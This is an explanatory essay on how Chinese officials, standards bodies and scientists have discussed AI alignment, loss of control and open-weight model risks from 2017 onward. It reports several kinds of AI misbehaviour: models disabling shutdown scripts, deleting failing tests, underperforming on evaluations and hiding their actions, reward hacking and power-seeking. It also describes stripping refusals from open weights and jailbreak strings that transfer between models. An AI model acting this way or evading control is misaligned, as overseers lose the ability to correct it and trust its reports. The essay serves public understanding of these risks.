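# Chinese discussion of AI alignment, loss of control and open-source model risks

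## What the Chinese terms mean and who speaks with what authority

Chinese debate about AI risks takes place in government plans, technical standards, speeches, academic papers, company pledges and social media, and it has changed considerably in under ten years. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, *Full Translation*, 2017). In September 2026 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, published a catalogue of AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It cites reports that a few models, when told to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. It also reports signs that AI is improving itself at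 a growing pace, and urges vigilance over whether the speed and direction of that improvement will escape human control.

The contrast is easy to overstate, because the State Council already wanted "safe, reliable, and controllable" development in 2017, and TC260 still called promoting AI innovation its "first priority" (第一要务) in 2026. Much of the difference lies in which dangers each body feared. The Chinese vocabulary tends to obscure this because the same few stock terms cover subversive chatbot answers, a chip embargo and a machine that will not switch off.

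### Three dangers

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision) to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. The remaining tests pass, but the program is still broken. Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that the system pursues something other than what people intended. Alignment (对齐) is the work of making a system pursue what people intend and value. TC260's drafters described a subtler case, in which models notice that they are being evaluated and deliberately perform worse, or conceal what they have done, to get a better evaluation result.

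Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. The disabled shutdown script is a small example of the behaviour, but not yet evidence of a catastrophe, because somebody in a laboratory can still cut the power. People fear a system so capable, and running in so many places, that cutting the power in one of them would no longer help. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but ordinary engineering faults could also cause it.

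Open-weight models raise a different problem, misuse, which is harm that a person intends and does not require the model to misbehave. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and run or modify them. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse requests for malicious code. A criminal could then download the weights and remove the refusals by training the model a little further on examples of compliant answers. The developer may never hear of it.

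The developer also cannot take the model back. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can repair it, block a customer or withdraw it altogether. Published weights are ordinary files, and each copy works without any contact with the firm that made it, even if the firm deletes the original. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither developer nor regulator can see where they went. They put the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on one sharing platform at more than 100,000. TC260 also notes that nobody can send a single repair to every copy of an open model. In practice, hardware limits who can use a copy, since the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of it to run at full capacity.

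### The words

The hardest term is *anquan* (安全). English separates safety, which is mostly about accidents, from security, which is mostly about enemies. Mandarin generally has one word for both, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, so translators have to choose. When TC260 circulated a draft standard for generative AI services in May 2024, its own English title used "security". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology changed this to "safety" in its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), because the draft deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. But neither word fits very well with the first category of risk in the draft's appendix, which is content that violates "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power.

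The government's own translators are no more consistent. The bilingual text of Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), translates *anquan* as "security", "secure" and "safety and security". Where the English has "safety and security", the Chinese gives development and *anquan* equal weight, but the English does not. Webster traces the pairing to 2014, when Xi declared each the condition of the other. Xi was speaking about national security in general, and the formula has since been included in the regulation on generative AI.

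*Anquan* is such a broad term that TC260's latest catalogue lists both models deceiving their evaluators and foreign governments cutting off chip supplies as "inherent" *anquan* risks. When an official promises more attention to AI *anquan*, readers can tell only from the surrounding text whether the official means censorship, hackers, sanctions or a runaway model.

Foreign readers have disagreed about what Chinese companies mean by *anquan*. In December 2024 a group of Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a set of AI *anquan* commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took them as a sign of surprising agreement between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, objected that ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed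 to the final version of the content standard. That standard requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, refreshed monthly, and lists violations of core socialist values as the first risk. Colville is right that the companies use the word for political content, but they may use it for other risks too, and a firm can test its models for both forbidden opinions and dangerous chemistry.

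Controllable (可控) is another long-standing technology policy term with several meanings. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean human oversight of a machine. Loss of control shares a character with it but usually refers more narrowly to the AI system itself, which is why Arcesati found Xi's use of the phrase notable.

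Even the meaning of "loss of control" varies, however. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the previous edition of TC260's framework on "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The danger there is misuse by a terrorist who learns from a chatbot. In the 2026 edition, the drafters also apply the phrase to a single robot that goes wrong in an automated warehouse.

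Chinese writers often say "value alignment" (价值对齐) where English speakers would say alignment, and the phrase leaves open whose values they mean. TC260 uses "alignment" in two senses within a few pages. It writes that insufficient "safety alignment" in training leaves a model without a proper grasp of safety rules, a sense Western labs would recognise. It also writes that false or biased training data can disturb a model's value alignment and lead it to produce illegal information, which in China includes a good deal of political speech. Xi wants "humanity's common values" to shape the values of AI, but he put this in a passage on the diversity of civilisations, not the one on risk.

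The meaning of "open source" (开源) has changed, though the slogan containing it has not. In 2017 the State Council's principle of being "open-source and open" meant sharing code and research across many sectors. Webster observes that the drafters could not have foreseen large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, because the Google paper that led to them had only just appeared. When Xi encouraged open source and openness in 2026, his audience took him to be referring to downloadable models, though the term still has its older, broader meaning.

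### Who speaks

Final authority lies with the Party leadership, above all Xi. He made his fullest earlier remarks on AI in study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making circle, and outsiders saw only summaries.

The regulator that companies deal with most is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Developers must file a model with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public. TC260 works under the CAC. It drafted the latest framework with research institutes and companies under CAC guidance, according to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the policy newsletter Geopolitechs, interprets this as a strategy in which the CAC, after its rules on generative AI, was in no hurry to issue more binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly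 updates.

Other ministries have their own concerns. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service. Its minister, Chen Yixin, warned in a September 2026 essay that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). His warning concerns *anquan* in the sense of security against a foreign power. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for the industry and keeps a national database of software vulnerabilities, from which it issued an early warning about the AI agent OpenClaw in February 2026. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, covered that episode. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, wants AI used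 throughout the economy. In May 2026 it issued a policy on AI agents jointly with MIIT and the CAC.

State think tanks rank below the ministries. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to MIIT, helps write standards and runs safety evaluations. It has also listed "alignment resistance" among the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time), using "alignment" in its technical sense.

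Academics vary widely in how close they are to power. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names three well-connected figures in CnAISDA, the body that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes: the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. Most scholars have no such access, and Geopolitechs judges that much of the academic argument has had little effect on policy. The argument may still reach the public. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws largely on talks that scientists gave in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no foreign publicity. This is evidence against the suspicion that Chinese worry about AI is put on for foreigners.

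Companies help write the rules they are subject to. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group, along with state research centres and two of the largest state banks, helped write TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI. State media carry official positions to a mass audience. In July 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China Central Television (CCTV), explained the idea of tiered governance (分级管理), under which ordinary models are released freely, the most capable are reviewed and the most sensitive are withheld. Ordinary users talk about AI on platforms that check their identity and monitor what they post.

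### What each kind of text can prove

The order below runs from most to least authoritative. It is approximate because legal force and political weight differ. For example, a speech by Xi does not legally bind any company, but officials who ignore it take a serious risk.

| Kind of text | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulations, mandatory standards | The generative AI rules | What companies must do, though not how strictly anyone enforces it |
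| Speeches by the top leader | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Which subjects officials now have to take up |
| Joint ministry policies | The AI agent policy of May 2026 | What several ministries could agree to ask of developers |
| Non-binding frameworks and guides | TC260's framework | Which risks the regulator's experts recognise, and where standards may follow |
| Signed essays by officials | Chen Yixin on American models | What one institution wants others to worry about |
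| Expert drafts and academic papers | The Model Law on Artificial Intelligence | Which options are in circulation |
| Company pledges | The commitments of December 2024 | What firms will promise in public |
| State media commentary | Yuyuan Tantian on tiered governance | Which arguments the authorities are content for the public to hear |
| Social media posts | Users' comments on AI agents | What some people think and moderators leave up |

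Cheung and Wang explain that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the Model Law as independent research and labelled it an expert draft. No legislature or ministry had asked for it, though its title makes it sound like legislation.

TC260's framework is not compulsory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). It has also led to firmer rules. Sheehan and Singer found that within four months of the first edition, TC260 had published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. They believe the framework's main audience is domestic, despite the official English translation, partly because the regulator released it during China's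 own cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later.

A risk's inclusion in the catalogue is only weak evidence that it is a priority, though. The 2025 edition covered nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding rules. This partly explains their disagreement with Colville. The binding texts look much as Colville describes them, while the concern about runaway systems and open models that Sheehan and Singer noticed appears mostly lower in the table.

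Repeated statements are also weak evidence. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called in September 2026 for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". His remarks followed the closing passage of Xi's July speech almost phrase by phrase. They confirm that Xi's wording had become the official line, but they are not a second, independent opinion.

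It is more telling when a concern moves up the table, as loss of control may do. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world. If the final standard requires developers to guard against loss of control, a concern that TC260 first listed in a voluntary catalogue will have become a legal duty.

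## 2017–2022: catching up first, with control as a condition

Chinese companies were already spending heavily on AI when the government made it a national project. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, describe a bureaucracy "lurching into motion" well after the technology giants had started. In the summer of 2017, according to DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), investors' schedules were full of meetings with chatbot start-ups, and advertisements on the Shanghai metro offered English lessons taught by AI. That July, the State Council issued a plan that set dates and targets for developing AI.

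### A timetable for catching up

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Including related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's *anquan* risks |
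| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and norms |

A trillion yuan was then about $150 billion. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology soon added a three-year plan, translated into English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), with some concrete measures of progress up to 2020. The State Council gave figures for the size of the industry but not for the rules. It also expected China to be able to assess and control AI only by 2025, the same year as the theoretical breakthroughs.

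The State Council wanted to move quickly partly because other major countries were treating AI as a strategic technology and it considered China's own security position increasingly complex. At home, it wanted a new source of growth for a slowing economy and better services for an ageing population. It also hoped that AI would detect changes in the public mood early, which it thought indispensable to social stability. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, the plan ranks China second in the world for AI papers and patents and ahead in speech and image recognition. But the country still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

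On safety, the State Council wanted to "minimize risk" while "vigorously developing AI". The risks it listed were mostly social, such as lost jobs, invasions of privacy and strains on the law and international relations. Supervisors were to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. They were also to monitor algorithms from design through to use, and to consider how complex, uncertain and interpretable each system was. Little in the document suggests that officials expected machines to resist control. The closest it comes is a proposal to work with other countries to study "robot alienation", a term it does not explain.

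### Development and security

Xi's 2014 formula, that security and development depend on each other, applies easily to AI. A country that depends on foreign chips and software is insecure, so building its own faster is a security measure. Careful regulation helps the industry grow, because a serious accident could turn the public and the leadership against it.

The formula does not rank the two aims, however, and gives no rule for when they conflict. If a company's engineers want six more months to test a promising model, an official who favours release can quote the first half of the formula and one who favours delay can quote the second, both without contradicting Xi. This makes the formula useful to officials, but it also means that quoting it reveals very little about policy. Deadlines, funding and penalties are better evidence, and in 2017 most of the measurable commitments were to growth.

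The same person could stress either catching up or control. Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the Standing Committee of the national legislature on AI in 2018. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is the English version of the lecture. *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019), a set of slides by the founder of Concordia AI, quotes Tan telling the legislature that China must "first ensure" secure, controllable and reliable development. Another slide cites him calling the leap from narrow to general AI an inevitable trend.

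Tse also quotes a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI *anquan*. In a single sentence, it called for China to work with foreign researchers on opaque and biased algorithms, make AI more robust and promote its development "from narrow intelligence to general intelligence". The drafters evidently saw safety research as part of the path to more powerful systems. Companies also combined the two aims. Under Tencent's principles, any future general or superhuman AI should serve humanity's interests, while a Tencent vice president named building general AI as one of its laboratory's three strategic directions.

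### The principles of 2019 and the norms of 2021

Researchers were the first to include AI's more distant dangers in a public code. On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, released the Beijing AI Principles. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry league including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the bodies behind them. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, the text as published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, encourages continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do whatever humans can) and superintelligence. It also calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

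Three weeks later an expert committee set up by the science ministry issued eight governance principles. Zeng was also a member of this committee, as was Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). The official text is more guarded. It says researchers should anticipate risks from "increasingly advanced AI" and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the principles say AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and "gradually" achieve auditability and traceability. The committee did not define "controllable", set a date or name anyone to check compliance.

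The same committee was more specific in the Ethical Norms of September 2021. People must be able to refuse a service that uses AI, withdraw from an interaction with it and end an AI system's operation at any time. The committee also wanted AI to be "always under human control". These demands were unusually direct for the period, but they give people rights over a machine, and a right to switch it off is of little use if nobody is able to. A company could comply by providing an off switch, without asking whether a capable system might work around it. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) adds that the committee didn't specify how the norms would be enforced or any punishment for breaking them. The committee also told people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks, which again could support either side.

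### The early minority

Some scientists and philosophers had already gone much further. In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, one of China's leading machine learning researchers, published a short essay on strong AI, the usual Chinese term for AI at or beyond human level. He argued that its arrival would probably bring humanity's greatest crisis of survival, so serious researchers who thought they might succeed "should not touch strong AI", in Tse's translation. Huang Tiejun replied in the next issue of the same magazine, arguing that people could not stop at weak AI because nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence and the workings of the mind are still to be discovered. Logogram describes a 2015 article in which Huang hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, though he admitted that it might be a devil.

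Others came to the subject from outside AI research. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned that AI could bring the irreversible end of humanity, or at least of human history. Ding devoted a whole issue in English, *ChinAI Newsletter 14*, to his essay. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's internet firewall, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might evolve to the point of defending a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). Wang Yanyu (2020) argued in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risks") that existing governance could hardly contain strong AI, because ethical restraints and corporate self-regulation would both fail.

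The most detailed technical argument appeared in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Liu and Zhang had five co-authors, including Huang and Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. They wrote the paper for a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI that would be both safe and free of dependence on foreign technology. They defined strong AI as a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour, and expected it to come from machines modelled on the brain.

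Their argument begins with existing faults. Doctors can measure how often a brain-like machine diagnoses patients correctly, but they cannot see which facts about a patient it relied on or whether something irrelevant interfered. Software and hardware also fail in ordinary ways. A European rocket was lost because its hardware could not hold a high-precision number, and false assumptions in trading software contributed to a crash on Wall Street. Such failures would do far more damage if strong AI ran much of the economy.

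The next step is self-improvement. People would control the first version well enough, but a strong AI could write the rules for its own further development and become too advanced for people to understand. The authors borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human abilities as a landscape and computers as a rising sea. The turning point comes when the water reaches the ability to design AI.

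People can control a system while it is weak. Once it surpasses them and has a mind of its own, nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. The paper calls this the "treacherous turn" (背叛转折), a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The paper also compares the problem to an employer hiring an agent, except that this agent can devise strategies the employer never foresaw. Good behaviour in early tests is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour later, and methods that rely on watching what the system does may fail.

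The authors proposed that researchers make models interpretable. Since the values inside a neural network are hard to inspect, developers should also put explicit rules on individual actions and add a monitor that interrupts forbidden ones. They should shape the system's motives before it becomes too capable. Simple instructions cannot do this reliably, because a machine told to keep people smiling might just stimulate their facial muscles. Finally, developers should give the system human values, perhaps through evolutionary algorithms or reinforcement learning (training by reward). This is alignment in the technical sense, and it refers to the values of humans in general. Without these defences, the authors warned, if a sufficiently advanced AI set off an intelligence explosion, the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic", in the translation by Wasil and Durgin. Zhou had concluded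 that people should leave strong AI alone, but the authors wanted a controlled intelligence explosion.

The paper is much better on the danger than on the remedy. Logogram points out that the authors recommend evolutionary algorithms for instilling values and then call the task extremely difficult without simulating a whole brain. The monitor would judge a system's values from its behaviour, which the authors have just called an unreliable guide. They also recommend exploring how AI might develop "autonomous consciousness", which they list as a source of danger a few pages earlier. The most alarming steps in the paper's argument come from Bostrom, so it does not independently confirm them, but it does show that well-connected Chinese scientists took them seriously well before ChatGPT.

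Liu and colleagues complained that China lagged behind on AGI safety and that its academics and companies paid it little attention. A survey from the same year suggests that the worry was fairly common. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, collected 1,032 responses between May and July 2021, mainly from students, researchers and professionals. About 68% said that strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77% said that people should develop it. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. When asked to describe the risks, respondents mentioned loss of control most often.

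The sample is not representative, since the team distributed the questionnaire through WeChat and people chose whether to answer. Still, it is plausible that people would consider strong AI dangerous and also want to continue today's work. Most respondents did not expect strong AI within ten years, so the danger may have seemed too distant to justify stopping, and many thought it would bring large gains in productivity.

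Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in a 2022 speech that people had lost control of robots while the machines were still rudimentary. He said they had expected this to happen only when robots approached human intelligence. He meant that engineers already could not reliably steer neural networks. He worried more about bias and fraud with faked video than about a machine takeover.

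### ChatGPT and the chip controls

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Chinese commentators were soon asking why it had not come from China. The question was awkward because the 2017 plan had called for China to be level with the world's best by 2020. In February 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, compared the problem to football, where everyone dribbles and shoots but it is hard to be as good as Messi. The weaknesses that the State Council had listed in 2017 already explained much of why China had not produced ChatGPT first. Security scholars also discussed ChatGPT. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* includes a translated paper by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong on what its rise meant for national security.

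On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before the release, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. This was strong evidence for anyone arguing for speed, because a rival was now trying to keep China behind and a pause for caution could make a temporary gap permanent. The restrictions also made it more urgent for AI to be "controllable" in the sense of independent from foreign suppliers, which required faster development.

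A weakness in the case for speed is that a country in a hurry has less time to find out whether its systems are safe. The Beijing principles aimed to avoid a race through cooperation but included no proposal for what China should do if cooperation failed. In *AI Under Heaven—01*, a 2026 newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Alex Colville attributed the safety problems of some Chinese models partly to export controls on chips, because researchers short of computing power prioritise building models over testing them.

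## 2023–2024: extreme risk enters expert and official writing

In late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo mentioned general AI for the first time in the published summary of a meeting. In one sentence, it told officials to take developing general AI seriously, build an "innovation ecosystem" and take risk prevention seriously. Heide points out in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or simply a general-purpose system. In the South China Morning Post, Jiang and Feng interpreted this as the leadership going public with its concerns about AGI. That is probably too strong, since most of the sentence is about building the technology and the part on risk doesn't mention any specific risk.

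The city government of Beijing, where many of the leading AI companies are based, followed with two plans within weeks. Both mainly addressed shortages of computing power and data. The city planned subsidies, a pool of computing power for local teams and extra capacity from neighbouring provinces. It also wanted security reviews, a form of political screening, for any model that could sway public opinion on a large scale, and more technical research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐).

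On 30 May 2023, Xi chaired a Party meeting that called for better security governance of AI. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023), the meeting also stressed the need to safeguard political security, which in Party language mainly means the Party's own rule.

### Scientists and diplomats

That week the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among more than 370 signatories. The list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and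 Technology Institute. Very few Chinese researchers signed, given that China produced about a quarter of the world's top AI researchers by Wasil and Durgin's figures. The count is weak evidence of how many Chinese scientists agreed with the statement, because an American group organised it in English.

Zeng went further than the others. He also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). On 18 July 2023 he briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI. He described current AI systems as information-processing tools with no real understanding, but said they could still cause human extinction, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). He said a system could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what death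 is. In the longer term, he said, people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke at the same meeting. In Zhang (2023), *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, he urged countries to stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He said they should ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can press a stop button at critical moments. He singled out misuse by terrorists as a threat to peace. He also accused "a certain developed country", an obvious reference to the United States, of obstructing others' technology to preserve its hegemony. He did not explain how a machine might escape human control or why the stop button might fail.

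### Bletchley and the red lines

In October 2023 Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to always remain under human control. The science ministry's expert committee had used nearly the same words in its 2021 norms. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, considers this the point at which the top leadership endorsed the principle, and notes that the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan had chaired the committee. The experts' phrase thus reached Xi in just over two years. It is less clear whether he also accepted their reasons for it, because the initiative is short and mostly concerns fair access and international rules.

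A few weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and former AI researcher, represented China at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China signed the resulting declaration with the United States, the European Union and others. The governments recognised substantial risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", using "alignment" in its technical sense.

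Sheehan warns against reading too much into China's signature. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would write the rules on AI without them. The government would therefore have had good reason to sign even if it thought the danger was imaginary.

In the same month as Xi's initiative, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at Ditchley Park in England, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The participants' proposals were more specific than the initiative's. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

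The second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes five red lines. AI Safety in China reports that 24 experts signed it, among them Yao, Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI. Under two of the red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its power. The other three cover cyberattacks, deception and assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

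According to Wasil and Durgin, the scientists at Ditchley Park had already agreed that if a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies. Developers would also have to satisfy regulators beforehand, including during the training of the most advanced models, that their systems wouldn't cross a red line. The rule about copies is very hard to apply to open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. Taken literally, it would require a developer to rule out the crossing of any red line before publishing the weights, including by versions that other people modify later.

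The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. At a third meeting in Venice later in 2024, participants again wanted developers to prove to their home governments that their AI systems would stay within such limits.

### How alignment became a Chinese research subject

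Chinese laboratories that hoped to match ChatGPT had a practical reason to learn alignment methods, because developers had made chatbots useful partly by using one of them, training on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of AI held a full day of talks on frontier safety with leading Chinese and Western computer scientists. By the following spring, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier systems. Eleven groups wrote a large share of them. Sheehan adds that most of the work came from universities and often built on Western research, while the leading Chinese companies published rather little.

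The most ambitious early work was *AI Alignment*, a survey of the whole field led by Peking University. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use "alignment" in its technical sense and focus more on a system's objectives than on its abilities. They argue that AI has a growing effect on society and brings serious risks, that misalignment is a major source of those risks, and that alignment research can reduce them.

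Much of the survey explains how a system comes to have the wrong objective. One way is reward hacking, in which the system learns to raise its score without doing the job, because developers usually cannot measure exactly what they want and reward something close to it instead. The people who grade a system's answers can also be inconsistent or biased, and some tasks are too hard for them to judge. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that more capable systems exploit a badly specified reward more, so greater capability alone may make the problem worse.

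Even with a perfect reward, an AI can learn the wrong goal, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In the computer game CoinRun, an AI player learned to reach a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the player often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It still played skilfully, but it had learned the wrong goal, and nobody could have seen this while the coin stayed in its usual place.

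A catastrophe would require more than the kind of failure seen in a video game. People would have to build superintelligent systems, those systems would have to pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human values, and people would have to lose control of the future as a result. Ji and colleagues call the likelihoods of these steps "non-trivial". They argue that a capable system may seek power and avoid being shut down, even if nobody designed it to, because power is useful for almost any objective.

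Gao Wen co-authored both the survey and the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues. The survey has a firmer technical basis because it draws on experiments as well as thought experiments. The experiments support the claim that systems can learn unintended goals, but the survey's later claims about superintelligence and humanity's future still rest on argument, mostly borrowed from Western researchers. Some of the co-authors worked in Britain and the United States, so the survey is better evidence that Chinese scientists had joined an international field than that China had a distinctive view of it.

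Ji and colleagues set four aims for alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They use "controllability" to refer only to the behaviour of the AI system, which is much narrower than what "controllable" means in Chinese technology policy.

The paper summarised both sides of the debate over open models. Publishing a model lets outsiders find and fix its faults, and it reduces the control a few large companies have over the technology. But people can also retrain a published model to help with chemical or biological weapons, or use it to attack models whose weights are secret. In one experiment, researchers used the open Vicuna models to find strings of text that defeated their safeguards, and the same strings worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. An open model can therefore make closed models less safe, and its developer may never notice.

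The February 2024 version reported a prevailing view that releasing existing models posed no significant risk, but left open whether releasing more advanced ones would be wise. Before a release, developers could measure how easily someone might retrain the model for harm, and then publish it in stages. The best-known open models it listed were Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna, none of them Chinese. The prevailing view depended on how weak models were then, so it offers little reassurance about much stronger ones.

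### Whose values

Ji and colleagues wrote about human values in general but acknowledged that a single reward model may not capture the values of a diverse society. Zhang Bo, the AI pioneer, had argued in 2022 that people first needed to clarify what "moral" means, with help from lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers. Zeng doubted that it was safe for AI to copy human conduct. He wrote that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants, and asked why it should be kind to humans if they are unkind to other forms of life. He thought the main obstacle to coexistence "lies in humans, not AI", which would mean that value alignment requires people to change as well as machines.

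The regulators were instead concerned with stopping chatbots from producing forbidden content. The same training methods serve both purposes. Suppose a company pays graders to compare two answers about the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, one factual and one evasive. If the company tells them to favour the evasive answer, the model learns to evade, just as it would learn to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe. Engineers can call both kinds of training value alignment.

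TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI set more exact rules for illegal or unhealthy user input than for dangerous model abilities. In Wasil and Durgin's translation, TC260 tells providers to suspend a user who enters such material three times in a row or five times in a day. It also tells them to "treat with caution" any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but gives no threshold for any of these abilities.

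Political obedience does not prove that a model is aligned in the wider sense, because a model that reliably gives approved answers could still cheat on a programming task or hide what it has done. The two overlap in practice, since a company that cannot stop its chatbot from discussing Tiananmen will probably also struggle to stop it from discussing nerve agents. Censorship may have given Chinese developers an early reason to invest in methods that are also useful for safety, while directing much of the effort towards what a model says rather than what it is trying to do.

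### Advocates and doubters

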